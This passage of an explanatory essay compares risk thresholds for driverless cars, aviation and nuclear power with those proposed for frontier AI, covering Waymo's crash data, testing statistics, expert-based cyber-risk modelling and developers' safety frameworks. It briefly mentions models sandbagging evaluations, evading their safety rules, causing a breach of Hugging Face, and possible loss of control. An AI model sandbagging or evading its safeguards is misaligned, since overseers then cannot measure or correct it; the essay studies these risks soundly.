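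The international rules use nearly the same comparison. A United Nations forum adopted a regulation for fully driverless systems on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). UN News (2026) reports that the cars must match or exceed a competent human driver, and that manufacturers must have their safety management audited and keep monitoring the cars after sale.

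The British department considered a numerical standard. One respondent and one workshop participant had suggested requiring self-driving cars to have a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers, or to perform as well as the safest few per cent of them. The department gave several reasons against this. Britain has too few self-driving cars to produce statistically significant results soon, human crash rates vary between types of road, and some police forces have had trouble recording collisions. Crash statistics are also available only after the cars are on the road, but the transport secretary has to authorise the cars beforehand.

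The draft instead lists ten principles, mostly about behaviour, such as obeying traffic law, anticipating hazards and being predictable to others. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering a similar test for automated lane-keeping, with the benchmark being a driver good enough to start training as a driving examiner. The British department reasons that if each car behaves like a careful driver, the fleet will be as safe as careful drivers. This is plausible but not certain, because a car might pass every test of ordinary driving and still occasionally make a mistake no human would make, such as failing to recognise a person in a carnival costume.

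### The European number

The European Union gives a number in a footnote to the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which governs the approval of fully automated vehicles. The regulation defines an unreasonable risk as an overall risk higher than that of a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations, much like the French railway rule that a new system must be at least as safe as the old one. Manufacturers choose their own criteria for showing that a vehicle meets this standard. The footnote gives 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation, or one death in ten million hours, as an indicative example, and manufacturers may use a different measure if they can justify it. The Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) added requirements for automated parking and left the footnote unchanged.

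Concorde's systems had the same limit of 10⁻⁷ per hour, but that limit counted severe accidents, each of which could kill everyone on board, while the European limit counts deaths. For a fleet of 100,000 driverless taxis that each drive ten hours a day, the European limit would allow about 36 deaths a year. Because the limit is set per hour, it is stricter per mile for faster vehicles. It would allow one death per 200 million miles for a city taxi averaging 20 miles an hour, and one per 600 million miles for a motorway coach averaging 60.

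The number also falls short of the standard in the regulation's main text. According to guidance from the Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC), it comes from aggregate data on European road accidents. It therefore leaves out the performance of careful and competent drivers and the state of the technology, which manufacturers are to consider under the regulation where data are available. A manufacturer that used only the footnote's figure would be comparing its car with the average of everyone on the road.

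In feedback on the draft regulation, the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road-safety organisation, warned against judging automated parking by decades-old national figures that cover many kinds of vehicle. It wanted recent data for the particular service and area, and a higher level of safety than the current one. This is a good objection because human drivers presumably kill far fewer people per hour in car parks than on open roads, so a parking system could meet a limit calculated from all driving and still be more dangerous than the drivers it replaces.

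### How much safer do people want the cars to be?

Several researchers have asked the public how much risk from self-driving cars is acceptable. Peng Liu, Run Yang and Zhigang Xu surveyed 499 people in China for *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self-Driving Vehicles?* (2019). Some respondents judged self-driving cars and others judged human-driven ones, saying whether the risk was acceptable at different frequencies of traffic harm. For each kind of car, the researchers fitted a curve showing how acceptance fell as the risk rose. They then compared the risk levels at which the two kinds of car were accepted by equal shares of respondents.

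For respondents to find a self-driving car as tolerable as a human-driven one, it had to be four to five times as safe. Half of them would regard the risk as broadly acceptable only if it were about 100 times lower than the current risk of traffic.

Separate groups judged the two kinds of car, so the stricter standard for machines emerged from comparing their answers, and nobody had to state it outright. But the exact multiples depend heavily on the fitted curves, which assume that acceptance changes by the same number of percentage points for each tenfold change in risk. If that number were 15, a 5-point error in measured acceptance would change the multiple by a factor of about two. Like the League of Women Voters in 1978, respondents also didn't have to pay for the extra safety or wait for it.

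In another paper, *Machines versus humans* (2019), Liu, Du and Xu ran five experiments with 1,267 participants, who read descriptions of crashes. They tended to judge a crash to be more severe when it involved a self-driving car, even if someone else had caused it. The researchers attributed this to negative feelings that people already had about the technology.

A regulator could reasonably give less weight to a demand for safety that comes from unfamiliarity, since it may fade as people get used to the cars. But people have better reasons to want a wide safety margin. A passenger in a driverless car can't reduce the risk by slowing down in the rain, and one software fault can affect thousands of cars at once.

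British participants asked for a lower level of safety. In six public workshops commissioned by the Department for Transport, they gave moderate support to using a careful and competent driver as the benchmark. They were more willing to accept it once they understood that it was stricter than an average driver. A survey by the consultancy DG Cities found that a standard above careful human driving could significantly increase public support for the cars.

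### The cost of waiting

A strict safety standard can lead to more deaths if it keeps a safer technology off the road. *The Enemy of Good* (2017), a RAND Corporation report by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves, estimated how many more there could be if the United States delayed self-driving cars. It compared allowing the cars once they were 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they were 75% or 90% safer. The comparison covered 500 scenarios with different assumptions about how fast the cars would improve and spread and how much people would drive.

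In the model, waiting to introduce self-driving cars hardly ever saved lives, and in some scenarios it led to more than half a million additional deaths over the following decades. These results are not forecasts, and they depend on early cars continuing to improve once they are on the road instead of remaining only 10% safer.

They also depend on how the public reacts to crashes. If 40,000 people died on the roads each year and early self-driving cars covered a tenth of all miles with 10% fewer deaths per mile, they would save 400 lives a year, or 4,000 in a decade. If much better cars later covered half of all miles with 90% fewer deaths per mile, they would save 18,000 lives a year. If anger about early crashes delayed these better cars by three months, 4,500 people would die as a result, more than the early cars had saved in a decade. Liu, Du and Xu drew a similar lesson from their experiments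 and warned that a lenient policy could put people off the technology.

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, cites the RAND study to explain why it doesn't wait until its cars are perfect. Its choice has been less stark than the one in the study's model, because it could start with a limited fleet in a few cities, and its cars there have been much more than 10% safer than human drivers.

### The crash record of one fleet

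By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver, in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. It compares its crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas and on the same kinds of street, excluding freeways. Because some districts are more dangerous than others, it gives more weight to the places where its own cars drive most. It counts crashes regardless of fault and includes injuries to people outside its cars.

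Waymo reports 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or death, about three instead of an expected 58. It had 82% fewer crashes in which an airbag inflated and 82% fewer with any reported injury. The reduction in injury crashes varied a great deal between types:

| Type of crash with any injury | Expected at human rates | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles colliding at intersections | 404 | 15 | 96% |
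| One vehicle running into the back of another | 169 | 88 | 48% |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | 97% |
| Vehicles colliding side to side | 68 | 12 | 82% |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| Motorcycle | 43 | 8 | 82% |

Waymo did this analysis itself, which is a reason for caution. But it published the method in peer-reviewed journals, and anyone can download the data and check them against the crash reports Waymo has to file with the federal road-safety regulator. In a study of 25 million miles that Waymo did with the insurer Swiss Re, the cars had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than human drivers overall and 90% fewer than people driving the newest models, so newer vehicles explain little of the difference.

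The comparison has some weaknesses. Drivers fail to report about a third of injury crashes to the police, so Waymo raises the human injury rate. Without that correction, the reduction would be about 74% instead of 82%. Waymo also can't adjust for the time of day, because the data on human mileage are yearly averages. In addition, none of these cities gets much snow. These problems seem unlikely to account for most of a reduction this large.

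Waymo acknowledges that it hasn't yet driven enough miles to make a separate claim about deaths. American drivers have a little over one death per 100 million miles, so about three deaths would be expected over this distance, and chance alone could easily reduce three to one. Waymo instead combines deaths with serious injuries, and points to a study in which it simulated its software in real fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% of crashes when it replaced the other driver. This is encouraging, but simulating crashes that human drivers had can't test for new kinds that the software might cause.

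These results are much more useful for judging whether Waymo's cars are safer than the average driver than for answering the British question about careful drivers. Nobody records how many miles sober, attentive people drive, so Waymo can't calculate their crash rate. Its cars would still pass in the earlier example, where careful drivers crashed half as often as average. They would fail on injury crashes only if careful drivers' injury crash rate were more than 82% below average.

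They also seem to meet the lower of the two levels in Liu, Yang and Xu's survey, but they fall far short of the higher one, which is 100 times as safe. An 82% reduction makes a car between five and six times as safe, though that figure is for injuries rather than deaths.

Waymo's data also support the British department's doubts about a numerical target. The company had 0.86 injury crashes per million miles in Los Angeles and 0.81 in Atlanta. The human rate was 2.49 in Los Angeles and 6.44 in Atlanta, so Waymo's rates were 65% and 87% lower. If a regulator required 70% fewer injury crashes than human drivers, Waymo would pass in Atlanta and fail in Los Angeles, despite having almost the same crash rate in both cities.

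Waymo says the comparison isn't meant to show that its cars are safe enough. It decides whether they are before each software release, using a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the risk is not unreasonable. The crash record then helps check whether that decision was right.

### Who gets the extra safety?

Average risk can fall while the risk to some people rises. Suppose 60 people in cars and 40 pedestrians die in a city's traffic each year. Self-driving cars cut deaths in cars to 20 but have trouble detecting people on foot, so pedestrian deaths rise to 50. Total deaths fall by 30%, but walking becomes 25% more dangerous.

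Under the European definition this might be allowed, because it compares the combined risk to occupants and other road users. The British draft tries to prevent it. In 2024 PACTS, a British transport-safety group, noted that the government planned a principle of equality and fairness to protect vulnerable road users. The draft now says that self-driving cars should avoid "any disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users", but doesn't define "disproportionate". The department's commentary is stricter, since it says the overall improvement shouldn't come at the expense of any group.

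In Waymo's record, injury crashes fell by more than 80% for pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists alike, so the problem in the imaginary city doesn't appear there. But the record can't show whether every smaller group benefited. The British draft mentions children and disabled people, but Waymo's comparison doesn't separate them from other pedestrians, and seven pedestrian crashes would be too few to divide further.

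People who never ride in a driverless car can also gain from it. A pedestrian was already at risk from the human driver whom the car replaces, and is now at less risk. She is better off than Jeb, the farmer under the flight path, who bears a new danger from other people's travel. This makes questions about compensation and fair shares much easier, although the lower risk won't help a taxi driver who loses his job.

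Her gain depends on the car replacing a human driver. If the passenger would otherwise have taken a train, the trip adds a car to her street, and with it some risk. Waymo argues that overall driving would have to grow by more than 80% before its cars caused a net increase in crashes. That figure seems to be a mistake that understates Waymo's case. If its cars have 82% fewer injury crashes per mile and replace only human driving, the miles on those trips could grow more than fivefold before injuries rose.

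### Why the comparison worked for cars

A self-driving car does the same job as a human driver, on the same streets, and endangers the same people. Regulators could therefore compare its risk with that of a human driver, without deciding what risk would be acceptable for a technology with different benefits. The comparison doesn't prove that the human level was good enough, and the British government wants to cut deaths and serious injuries on the roads by 65% by 2035. But a car that reduces the danger to everyone affected is easy to defend, even to someone who thinks the roads are far too dangerous.

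General-purpose AI has no single human activity to replace. A language model can write a letter, find a flaw in a bank's software or help someone with a biology experiment, and each use has different alternatives and could harm different people. Some narrower uses are more like driving. A hospital could compare software that reads X-rays with its radiologists by counting the tumours each misses in the same patients. But this would not show whether the underlying model could help a terrorist make a virus, and a person who died in the resulting pandemic might never have faced a comparable risk before.

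Miles driven are also a clear measure of exposure to road risk, and AI has no equivalent. If a regulator limited harm per answer, for example, a developer could halve its rate of harm by doubling the number of harmless answers, without making the public any safer.

Finally, cars have many small accidents. Waymo had about 180 crashes with injuries, enough to measure a rate and find out which types it needed to reduce. AI systems have small accidents too, and counting them may help to prevent similar ones. But a low rate of small accidents is weak evidence about a pandemic or a loss of control over AI, which could happen in a completely different way. The RAND argument for launching early also works only if people survive the early mistakes and can correct them, as they can with a few cars in a few cities but could not with an AI system that could kill everyone.

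## Can anyone show that an AI system meets such a number?

Waymo's cars had been in enough crashes for the company to measure a rate. Checking whether an AI system meets a limit on catastrophes also requires an estimate of their rate, but a regulator can't get one by counting events that have never happened. And the limits people propose to borrow from other domains are so low that a system's risk could be a thousand times the limit and the system could still run for years without an accident.

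### How much testing would it take?

Suppose a system fails at random, an average of *r* times per hour. The chance that it runs for *n* hours without failing is e^(−*rn*), which is about 5% when *rn* is 3. So if engineers run the system for *n* hours and see no failures, they can rule out, with 95% confidence, any failure rate above about 3/*n*. They can't claim a lower rate from the test alone, even if the true rate is zero.

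To show with 95% confidence that a system meets aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure per billion hours, testers would need to run it for about three billion hours, or 342,000 years, without such a failure. Running 10,000 copies at once would cut this to 34 years. A single failure in that time would raise the testing required to about 4.7 billion hours in total.

Even much looser limits take a lot of testing to verify. Showing that driverless vehicles meet the European Commission's example figure of one death in ten million hours would take 30 million hours of driving without a death. At 20 miles an hour, that is 600 million miles, more than twice what Waymo had driven by June 2026.

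Software engineers have known about the problem for decades. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA looked for ways around it and found none. One idea was to extrapolate from how quickly failures become rarer as programmers fix bugs, but this also took far too much testing. Another was to have several teams write the same program and use the output that most versions agree on. If each version fails once in 100,000 hours and the failures are independent, two versions will fail in the same hour only about once in ten billion hours. But different teams can make the same mistakes, and proving that they don't would also take an impossible amount of testing.

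Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). They showed that someone who starts with no strong opinion about a program and sees it run for *n* hours without a failure should give it only about an even chance of running another *n* hours without one. An engineer with good reasons to trust the program before the test can be more confident, but most of her confidence then comes from those reasons.

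Showing with 95% confidence that a chatbot causes fewer than one catastrophe per billion hours would take about three billion hours of use without a catastrophe. If 100 million people each used the chatbot for an hour a day, they would reach that total in a month. But they would also use it for 36.5 billion hours a year, so the limit would allow about 36 catastrophes a year. A sensible limit for catastrophes has to cover the whole world for a year, and there is only one world to observe. Four years without a global catastrophe would rule out, at 95% confidence, only a yearly risk above about 53%.

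The formula also assumes that every hour is like every other. Developers keep replacing their models, and an old model's clean record may not carry over to the new one. People who want to misuse a model also learn from experience. If a safeguard withstands 3,000 random attempts to get round it, the formula gives a failure rate below 1 in 1,000. But an attacker whose first hundred attempts fail will try something different, and once he succeeds he can tell everyone else how.

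### How do aviation and nuclear regulators manage?

Engineers calculate the probability of a disaster from the failure rates of parts, which fail often enough to count, rather than by flying a new airliner for three billion hours before selling it. They use event trees, which start from a problem such as a burst pipe and branch according to whether each safety system works, and fault trees, which trace a failure back to the combinations of smaller failures that could cause it.

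Suppose a reactor has two emergency cooling pumps and needs only one. Records from other plants show that this type of pump fails to start once in every 1,000 tries. If the pumps fail independently, both will fail once in a million tries, a rate engineers can calculate without observing that many. But if 5% of pump failures have a cause that disables both pumps, such as a flood or a mechanic making the same mistake on each, both will fail about once in 20,000 tries, 50 times as often.

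A second pump adds much less safety if it shares a weakness with the first, and the engineers' risk calculation will be wrong if they overlook this. They also have to think of every important way the plant could fail, and their records have to come from pumps working in similar conditions.

Regulators don't rely on these calculations alone. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) compared nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarines, and found that all five combine probabilities with deterministic checks, which test whether a system can cope with a specified emergency, however unlikely. An airliner has to be able to climb safely if an engine fails at the worst moment of takeoff. A reactor's emergency cooling has to work after a major pipe break, even if the worst single failure of a safety system happens at the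 same time.

The US Navy's submarine safety programme, SUBSAFE, certifies a submarine only on verifiable evidence, such as tests of materials, and excludes probabilistic estimates because nobody can verify them. According to Touzet and colleagues, submarine engineers do use such estimates outside certification for new technology without a track record, for example to study fires in lithium-ion batteries.

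Aviation regulators accept software developed under DO-178C, an industry standard that requires a stricter process the worse the consequences of an error could be. They don't ask for the probability of a software bug. An airliner that meets the one-in-a-billion limit therefore contains software that nobody has shown to meet such a number.

All of these methods are hard to apply to a large AI model. Touzet and colleagues point out that it has no parts that engineers can test separately, as they can test a pump. Its inner workings emerge from training rather than design, and developers have only a limited understanding of them. It has so many uses that nobody can list every emergency it must survive, and it may find ways around its safety rules.

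Touzet and colleagues argue that the probability of the most severe harms must be zero, and they want more research into AI that developers can prove is safe. Such a proof would be extremely valuable, but it would hold only if its assumptions were true. The deterministic checks in other industries don't guarantee zero risk either. For example, an airliner that can climb on one engine may still crash if both fail.

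However, AI needs people, computers or laboratories to cause many kinds of harm, and analysts can divide that part of the path to harm into steps.

### From a ransomware gang to an estimate

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, did this for nine kinds of cyberattack. Like the survey of five industries, their work comes mainly from SaferAI, an organisation that promotes this kind of risk modelling. For each kind of attack, they estimated the yearly loss without AI and then how much AI would increase it. They calculated the loss by multiplying the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage a successful attempt does.

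In one of Murray and colleagues' scenarios, a gang of about ten skilled criminals breaks into companies with 75 to 250 employees through a flaw in a public-facing web application, steals their data, encrypts their files and demands a ransom of around $100,000. To estimate the number of such gangs, the researchers started with about 700 groups and individuals who carry out ransomware attacks. They assumed that about 200 were gangs of this size, that 40% of those attacked companies of this size, that 40% of those both stole and encrypted data, and that 29% of those got in through a flaw of this kind, which leaves about ten gangs.

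They calculated the number of attempts per gang in three ways, getting 150 a year from how much work ten people can do, 350 from past successes, and 400 from how often a gang needs a payout to stay motivated. They settled on 200. Published statistics were of little use. One source counted 493 million ransomware attempts in 2022, which would mean about 160,000 per criminal, presumably because it included every automated scan or phishing email.

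These are their main estimates without AI, with the low and high values marking a 90% range:

| Factor | Low | Most likely | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gangs | 1 | 10 | 40 |
| Attempts per gang per year | 75 | 200 | 500 |
| Chance of getting into the network | 25% | 60% | 90% |
| Chance of running malicious code there | 20% | 50% | 90% |
| Chance of gaining an administrator's powers | 25% | 70% | 90% |
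| Chance of spreading to other machines | 50% | 65% | 80% |

Five more steps, such as finding the data and getting it out, each have a most likely chance of 80% to 90%. An attack succeeds only if every step does, so multiplying the most likely values gives an overall chance of about 6% (Murray and colleagues use about 10% elsewhere in the calculation). Ten gangs each making 200 attempts a year would succeed about 130 times. If each success cost the victim $1 million, an invented figure, the yearly loss would be about $130 million.

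This baseline is already very uncertain. The low values for the number of gangs and the attempts per gang give 75 attempts a year in total, and the high values give 20,000. The two are unlikely to be at the same extreme, but the number of gangs alone could change the total by a factor of 40.

### Adding AI to the model

There are no records of how much AI changes each factor, so Murray and colleagues asked 43 cybersecurity specialists for estimates, and nine agreed to take part. The experts looked at tasks from Cybench, a benchmark of hacking puzzles, and BountyBench, a benchmark that uses real flaws companies had paid people to find. For each of five tasks of increasing difficulty, they imagined that criminals had an AI able to solve that task and all the easier ones, then estimated factors such as how many attempts a gang would make.

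Each expert made 50 estimates, one for each of ten factors on each of five tasks. Every estimate included a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and the expert's confidence that the true value lay between them. The experts then discussed their reasons in an online workshop and made all the estimates again. This is a version of the Delphi method, which lets people learn from each other before they give a final answer.

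Murray and colleagues turned each expert's answers into probability distributions. A computer picked an expert at random, drew a value for each factor from that expert's distributions, multiplied the values, and repeated this many times. This produced a range of possible yearly losses in dollars, which they compared with the loss without AI.

The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of gangs, than about the chance of completing a step, and this disagreement grew as the imagined AI became more capable. A few very high estimates raised the average total loss above the middle half of the results. One expert's estimate was a third of the figure without AI, apparently because the expert had overlooked that figure. Another gave the same answer for every level of AI capability.

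The specialists covered only the ransomware scenario with the smaller companies. For the other eight scenarios, Murray and colleagues used a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to simulate five experts with different backgrounds. They also ran this method on the ransomware scenario to check it against the specialists' estimates. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but their estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. After these estimates were multiplied together, the increase in risk estimated by the human experts could be more than ten times that estimated by the simulated ones.

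A gap of that size could easily decide whether a system meets a threshold. Suppose a regulator required that AI no more than triple losses from ransomware. If the simulated experts estimated that losses would double and the human experts estimated that they would rise twentyfold, the system would meet the threshold only if the regulator used the simulated experts' estimate.

The model suggests that the best AI systems of October 2025 increased the risk in seven of the nine scenarios and reduced it in the other two, espionage by states and ransomware attacks on large companies. Murray and colleagues think the reductions are partly an artefact. Some ranges without AI had a long tail of high values, which raised their averages. The simulated experts often replaced these with narrower, more symmetrical ranges, so the average fell even where they thought AI made little difference.

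The model assumes that criminals have full access to the AI and that defenders don't respond with new protection, both of which could make its estimates too high. It also doesn't cover entirely new kinds of attack, which could make them too low. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. They published them so that other experts could see exactly where they disagree.

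The model also produces an average loss. Like the FAA's limit on expected casualties from rockets, this average doesn't distinguish many small events from one rare disaster. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that rare, enormous losses may account for much of the average, and that experts find such losses hard to estimate by intuition.

### The sceptics' case

A sceptic could admire this work and still refuse to use it as a safety test. The failure rate of the cooling pump came from records of pumps, but the estimated increase in ransomware came from nine people's opinions about what criminals would do with hypothetical software. An estimate of extinction risk would have even less evidence behind it. The Navy won't certify a submarine on the basis of a probability nobody can verify, and it knows far more about submarines than anyone knows about advanced AI.

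In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) confirm that the field hasn't settled how to do this. They reviewed each stage of risk management, including estimating likelihood and severity and deciding which risks to accept. They found a lack of stable scientific consensus, and safety practices at odds with established risk management. They also found that organisations don't properly carry out some practices that people agree on. For example, most don't systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems. They warn that a short list of open problems in an area may only mean that researchers don't yet understand the area well enough to identify them.

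A strict limit could make the estimates worse. Koessler and colleagues warn that it gives companies an incentive to produce low estimates. In a model like this, a company could do so without lying. Lowering each of ten factors by a fifth would reduce the result by almost 90%, and most of the changes would be well within the range that experts consider plausible. The company could also hire more optimistic experts, or leave out a scenario, which has the same effect as giving it a probability of zero.

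In an appendix to the official report on the 1986 Challenger disaster, the physicist Richard Feynman noted that estimates of the chance of losing a space shuttle ranged from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000. Working engineers gave the higher figures, and management gave the very low ones. NASA lost two shuttles in 135 flights.

### Nuclear power was once new too

Some participants in the OECD's discussion of AI thresholds replied that nuclear power was also new when discussion of thresholds for it began. The history of nuclear risk estimates partly supports this comparison. According to Touzet and colleagues, the *Reactor Safety Study* of 1975 was the first to use event trees and fault trees systematically to estimate the risk from nuclear plants. Reviewers led by the physicist Harold Lewis concluded in 1978 that the study had greatly understated its margins of error. In January 1979 the Nuclear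 Regulatory Commission said it no longer considered the study's overall risk figure reliable.

Two months later, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down after a series of equipment failures and human errors. Touzet and colleagues say that deterministic analysis had struggled to predict this kind of accident, while the new methods were well suited to it. The NRC issued numerical goals for a trial period in 1983 and adopted a final version in 1986, and engineers still use the methods. The approach was useful despite a bad first estimate, so flaws in early models of AI risk don't show that better ones are impossible.

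But reactor risk was easier to estimate than AI risk. American utilities had been running reactors commercially since the late 1950s, so the 1975 study could draw on years of experience with their parts. Engineers also understood the physics. They could study Three Mile Island afterwards and improve their models, whereas an AI catastrophe might leave nobody alive to do that.

### Can outsiders check the estimates?

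In one arrangement that Touzet and colleagues describe, the developer models the risk, independent experts audit the risk model, and a regulator compares the result with a limit set beforehand. This would make it much harder for the developer to cheat, because an auditor could notice that a scenario was missing or that all ten factors had been nudged in the same direction. The regulator could also choose the experts.

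Auditors can't supply data that don't exist, though, and there may not be many auditors. Murray and colleagues needed people who understood both AI and cybersecurity, and most of those they approached didn't take part.

A regulator could also compare the limit with the top of the estimated range instead of the best guess, so that a company couldn't pass on an optimistic best guess alone. But this would reward companies for reporting narrow ranges, and the simulated experts show how easy it is to produce a narrow range without knowing more.

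### What can a very uncertain estimate show?

A rough estimate is sometimes enough for a regulator to conclude that AI exceeds a risk limit. Suppose assessors can say only that the yearly chance of extinction from AI is between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 100. The top of that range is a thousand times the bottom, but even the bottom is ten times a limit of 1 in a million.

The difficulty is justifying the bottom of the range. A set of *n* tests without failures can't do this, because any failure rate from zero to 3/*n* is still possible. Observed failures help rule out rates near zero. For example, if a model gives dangerous instructions in 3 of 1,000 randomly chosen tests, the true rate is probably between 0.06% and 0.9%, far above one in a million. But estimating the chance of a catastrophe from that rate takes a risk model. For an event that has never happened, the bottom of the range rests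 on arguments that someone like Yann LeCun would reject.

Showing that a system meets the limit is much harder, because even the top of the range then has to be below one in a million. The burden of proof therefore matters a great deal. In aviation and nuclear power, companies have to show that they meet the standard, so a wide range counts against them. If a regulator instead had to prove that an AI system was too dangerous, the system might be allowed despite the same wide range.

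### Which harms are easiest to estimate?

The evidence is best for harms that happen often and that people record:

| Harm | Evidence | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Car crashes, missed tumours | Many cases, and human performance to compare with | Conditions differ between places |
| Fraud and ransomware | Many past attacks | Criminals and victims hide what happened |
| Attacks by states on power grids | A few past attacks | Nobody can run a realistic trial |
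| Biological attacks | A few past attacks, and tests of what a model knows | Knowledge is only one of the things an attacker needs |
| Loss of control, extinction | Arguments and expert opinion | No past cases and no agreed warning signs |

Even in the middle of the table, estimates can help compare precautions. Touzet and colleagues cite work by Luca Righetti that combines historical studies, expert judgement and forecasting to turn tests of a model's abilities into estimates of the probability and damage of bioterrorism. If two safeguards cost the same and one seems to cut the risk ten times as much, a company can choose between them without knowing the exact risk.

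The method of Murray and colleagues multiplies a baseline, so it doesn't work when the baseline is zero. If amateurs never attack uranium plants today, for example, multiplying the number of attacks by ten still gives zero, so somebody has to invent a starting number. The risk of losing control over AI is even harder to estimate, because nobody can test for it directly and researchers don't know which signs in a model's behaviour would show how likely it is. Models may also do worse on tests than they could, which is known as sandbagging, and evaluators who don't notice will underestimate what the models can do.

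A regulator who set a limit on ransomware losses could compare it with police and insurance records after a year or two and correct her risk model. She couldn't do that for extinction, where the borrowed limits are strictest. This is one reason developers have mostly set capability thresholds instead, since they can at least test what a model can do.

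## What have AI developers and lawmakers adopted so far?

As of October 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all say they want to keep the risk of catastrophe from their models low or acceptable, but none of their safety frameworks gives an acceptable probability. Neither do California's and New York's laws on frontier AI or the European Union's code of practice. Some of these documents do specify how many deaths or how much damage would count as a catastrophe.

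### The commitments made in Seoul

In May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. Each agreed to publish thresholds at which severe risks would be "deemed intolerable" unless adequately mitigated, and to explain how it had chosen them. Each also agreed that, in the extreme case, it would not develop or release a model if it couldn't keep the risks below its thresholds.

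The signatories could define a threshold by an estimate of risk, but also by a model's capabilities, its safeguards or the setting in which people would use it. A company could therefore keep its promise without ever stating a probability, and most did. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares the published policies of twelve developers, and capability thresholds are among the elements they share. (METR is a non-profit that tests AI models.)

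One of the twelve, Elon Musk's company xAI, did set a numerical limit in its *Risk Management Framework* of August 2025. A model had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions in tests before release. This limits how often the safeguard fails, not how often people are harmed. If the failures were independent and occurred at a rate of 1 in 20, someone who asked 14 such questions would have about an even chance of getting at least one answer, and the harm would depend on how they used it.

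### Three current frameworks

The versions in the table are Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July; Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published in April; and OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May.

| Company | How severe | How likely |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Harms such as "existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems" | Developers should show that attackers won't become "significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm" |
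| Google DeepMind | Harm at "severe scale", with no definition | Safeguards must reduce the "increase in likelihood of harm" to "an acceptable level" |
| OpenAI | "greater than 50 fatalities or $1 billion" in damage or losses from one incident | Risks that are "foreseeable and material" |

Anthropic's policy contains many numbers, but they measure things other than risk. For example, one of its capability thresholds is met if AI could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. An early version required a sixfold safety buffer between a model and the next dangerous level of ability. Anthropic dropped the figure in 2024 because it thought the science of testing models was too immature to determine how large the buffer should be.

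Anthropic originally committed to reducing the risk from its models to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, it also promised to pause if it couldn't implement adequate safeguards in time. Anthropic changed these commitments in February 2026, reasoning that if careful developers paused alone, the least careful ones would set the pace of development. It still commits to delaying in some situations, such as when it has a significant lead in building highly capable AI and can't yet make a strong case that the risk is contained.

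Anthropic now publishes a report every three to six months that explains whether it thinks the benefits of its models justify their risks. The chief executive and a designated safety officer make the decision. If their case depends heavily on the argument that other companies' models are dangerous anyway, the board and an oversight trust must approve it too. This is a form of cost-benefit analysis, but it doesn't set a limit in advance, as Koessler and colleagues recommend doing.

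Google DeepMind's main capability thresholds for misuse refer to "additional expected harm at severe scale". Expected harm normally means probability multiplied by severity, so the thresholds could be expressed as numbers. A model that added a 1-in-1,000 yearly chance of an attack with 10,000 deaths would add ten expected deaths a year, but the framework doesn't make clear whether that would meet the threshold.

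Google DeepMind treats a model's risk as acceptable if the model stays below all the company's capability thresholds. If a model crosses one of the thresholds for misuse, the company can still release it after deciding that safeguards have made the remaining risk acceptable. An internal "governance function" makes that decision and considers how well the safeguards work, how widely the model will be available, and what competitors' models can do. For cyberattacks, the company also recommends against higher levels of security, partly because they would hinder innovation. British regulators weigh the cost of safety too, but only for risks below a fixed upper limit.

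OpenAI estimates both the probability and the severity of harm from weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. It says it won't deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels, but it doesn't say what those levels are. For biological and chemical weapons, its tiers describe how much a model could help someone compared with the tools available in 2021. The company may treat a model as having reached a new threshold if it can't rule that out. This sensible precaution addresses uncertainty about the model's abilities, not the chance of an attack.

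The 50-death figure comes from a document OpenAI wrote to satisfy new laws. OpenAI's main internal policy, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. An attack that killed 200 people would therefore count as a catastrophe under the first document but might not count as severe harm under the second.

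OpenAI is rewriting its internal safety policy, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The change followed a breach of the AI company Hugging Face by OpenAI's models, and early evidence about a new model, Astra. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI said Astra might meet its "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity, and it confirmed this two weeks later in *Path to Astra* (2026). The designation indicates roughly what Astra can do, but not how likely it is to cause a catastrophe or what probability would be too high.

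### Why developers prefer capability thresholds

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include all three companies, defends this choice in *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025). The Forum accepts that risk thresholds are the most directly linked to harm and that aviation regulators use them successfully. But it thinks they are hard to apply to frontier AI, because frontier AI lacks aviation's accident data and well-understood failures, and its effects on society are hard to model.

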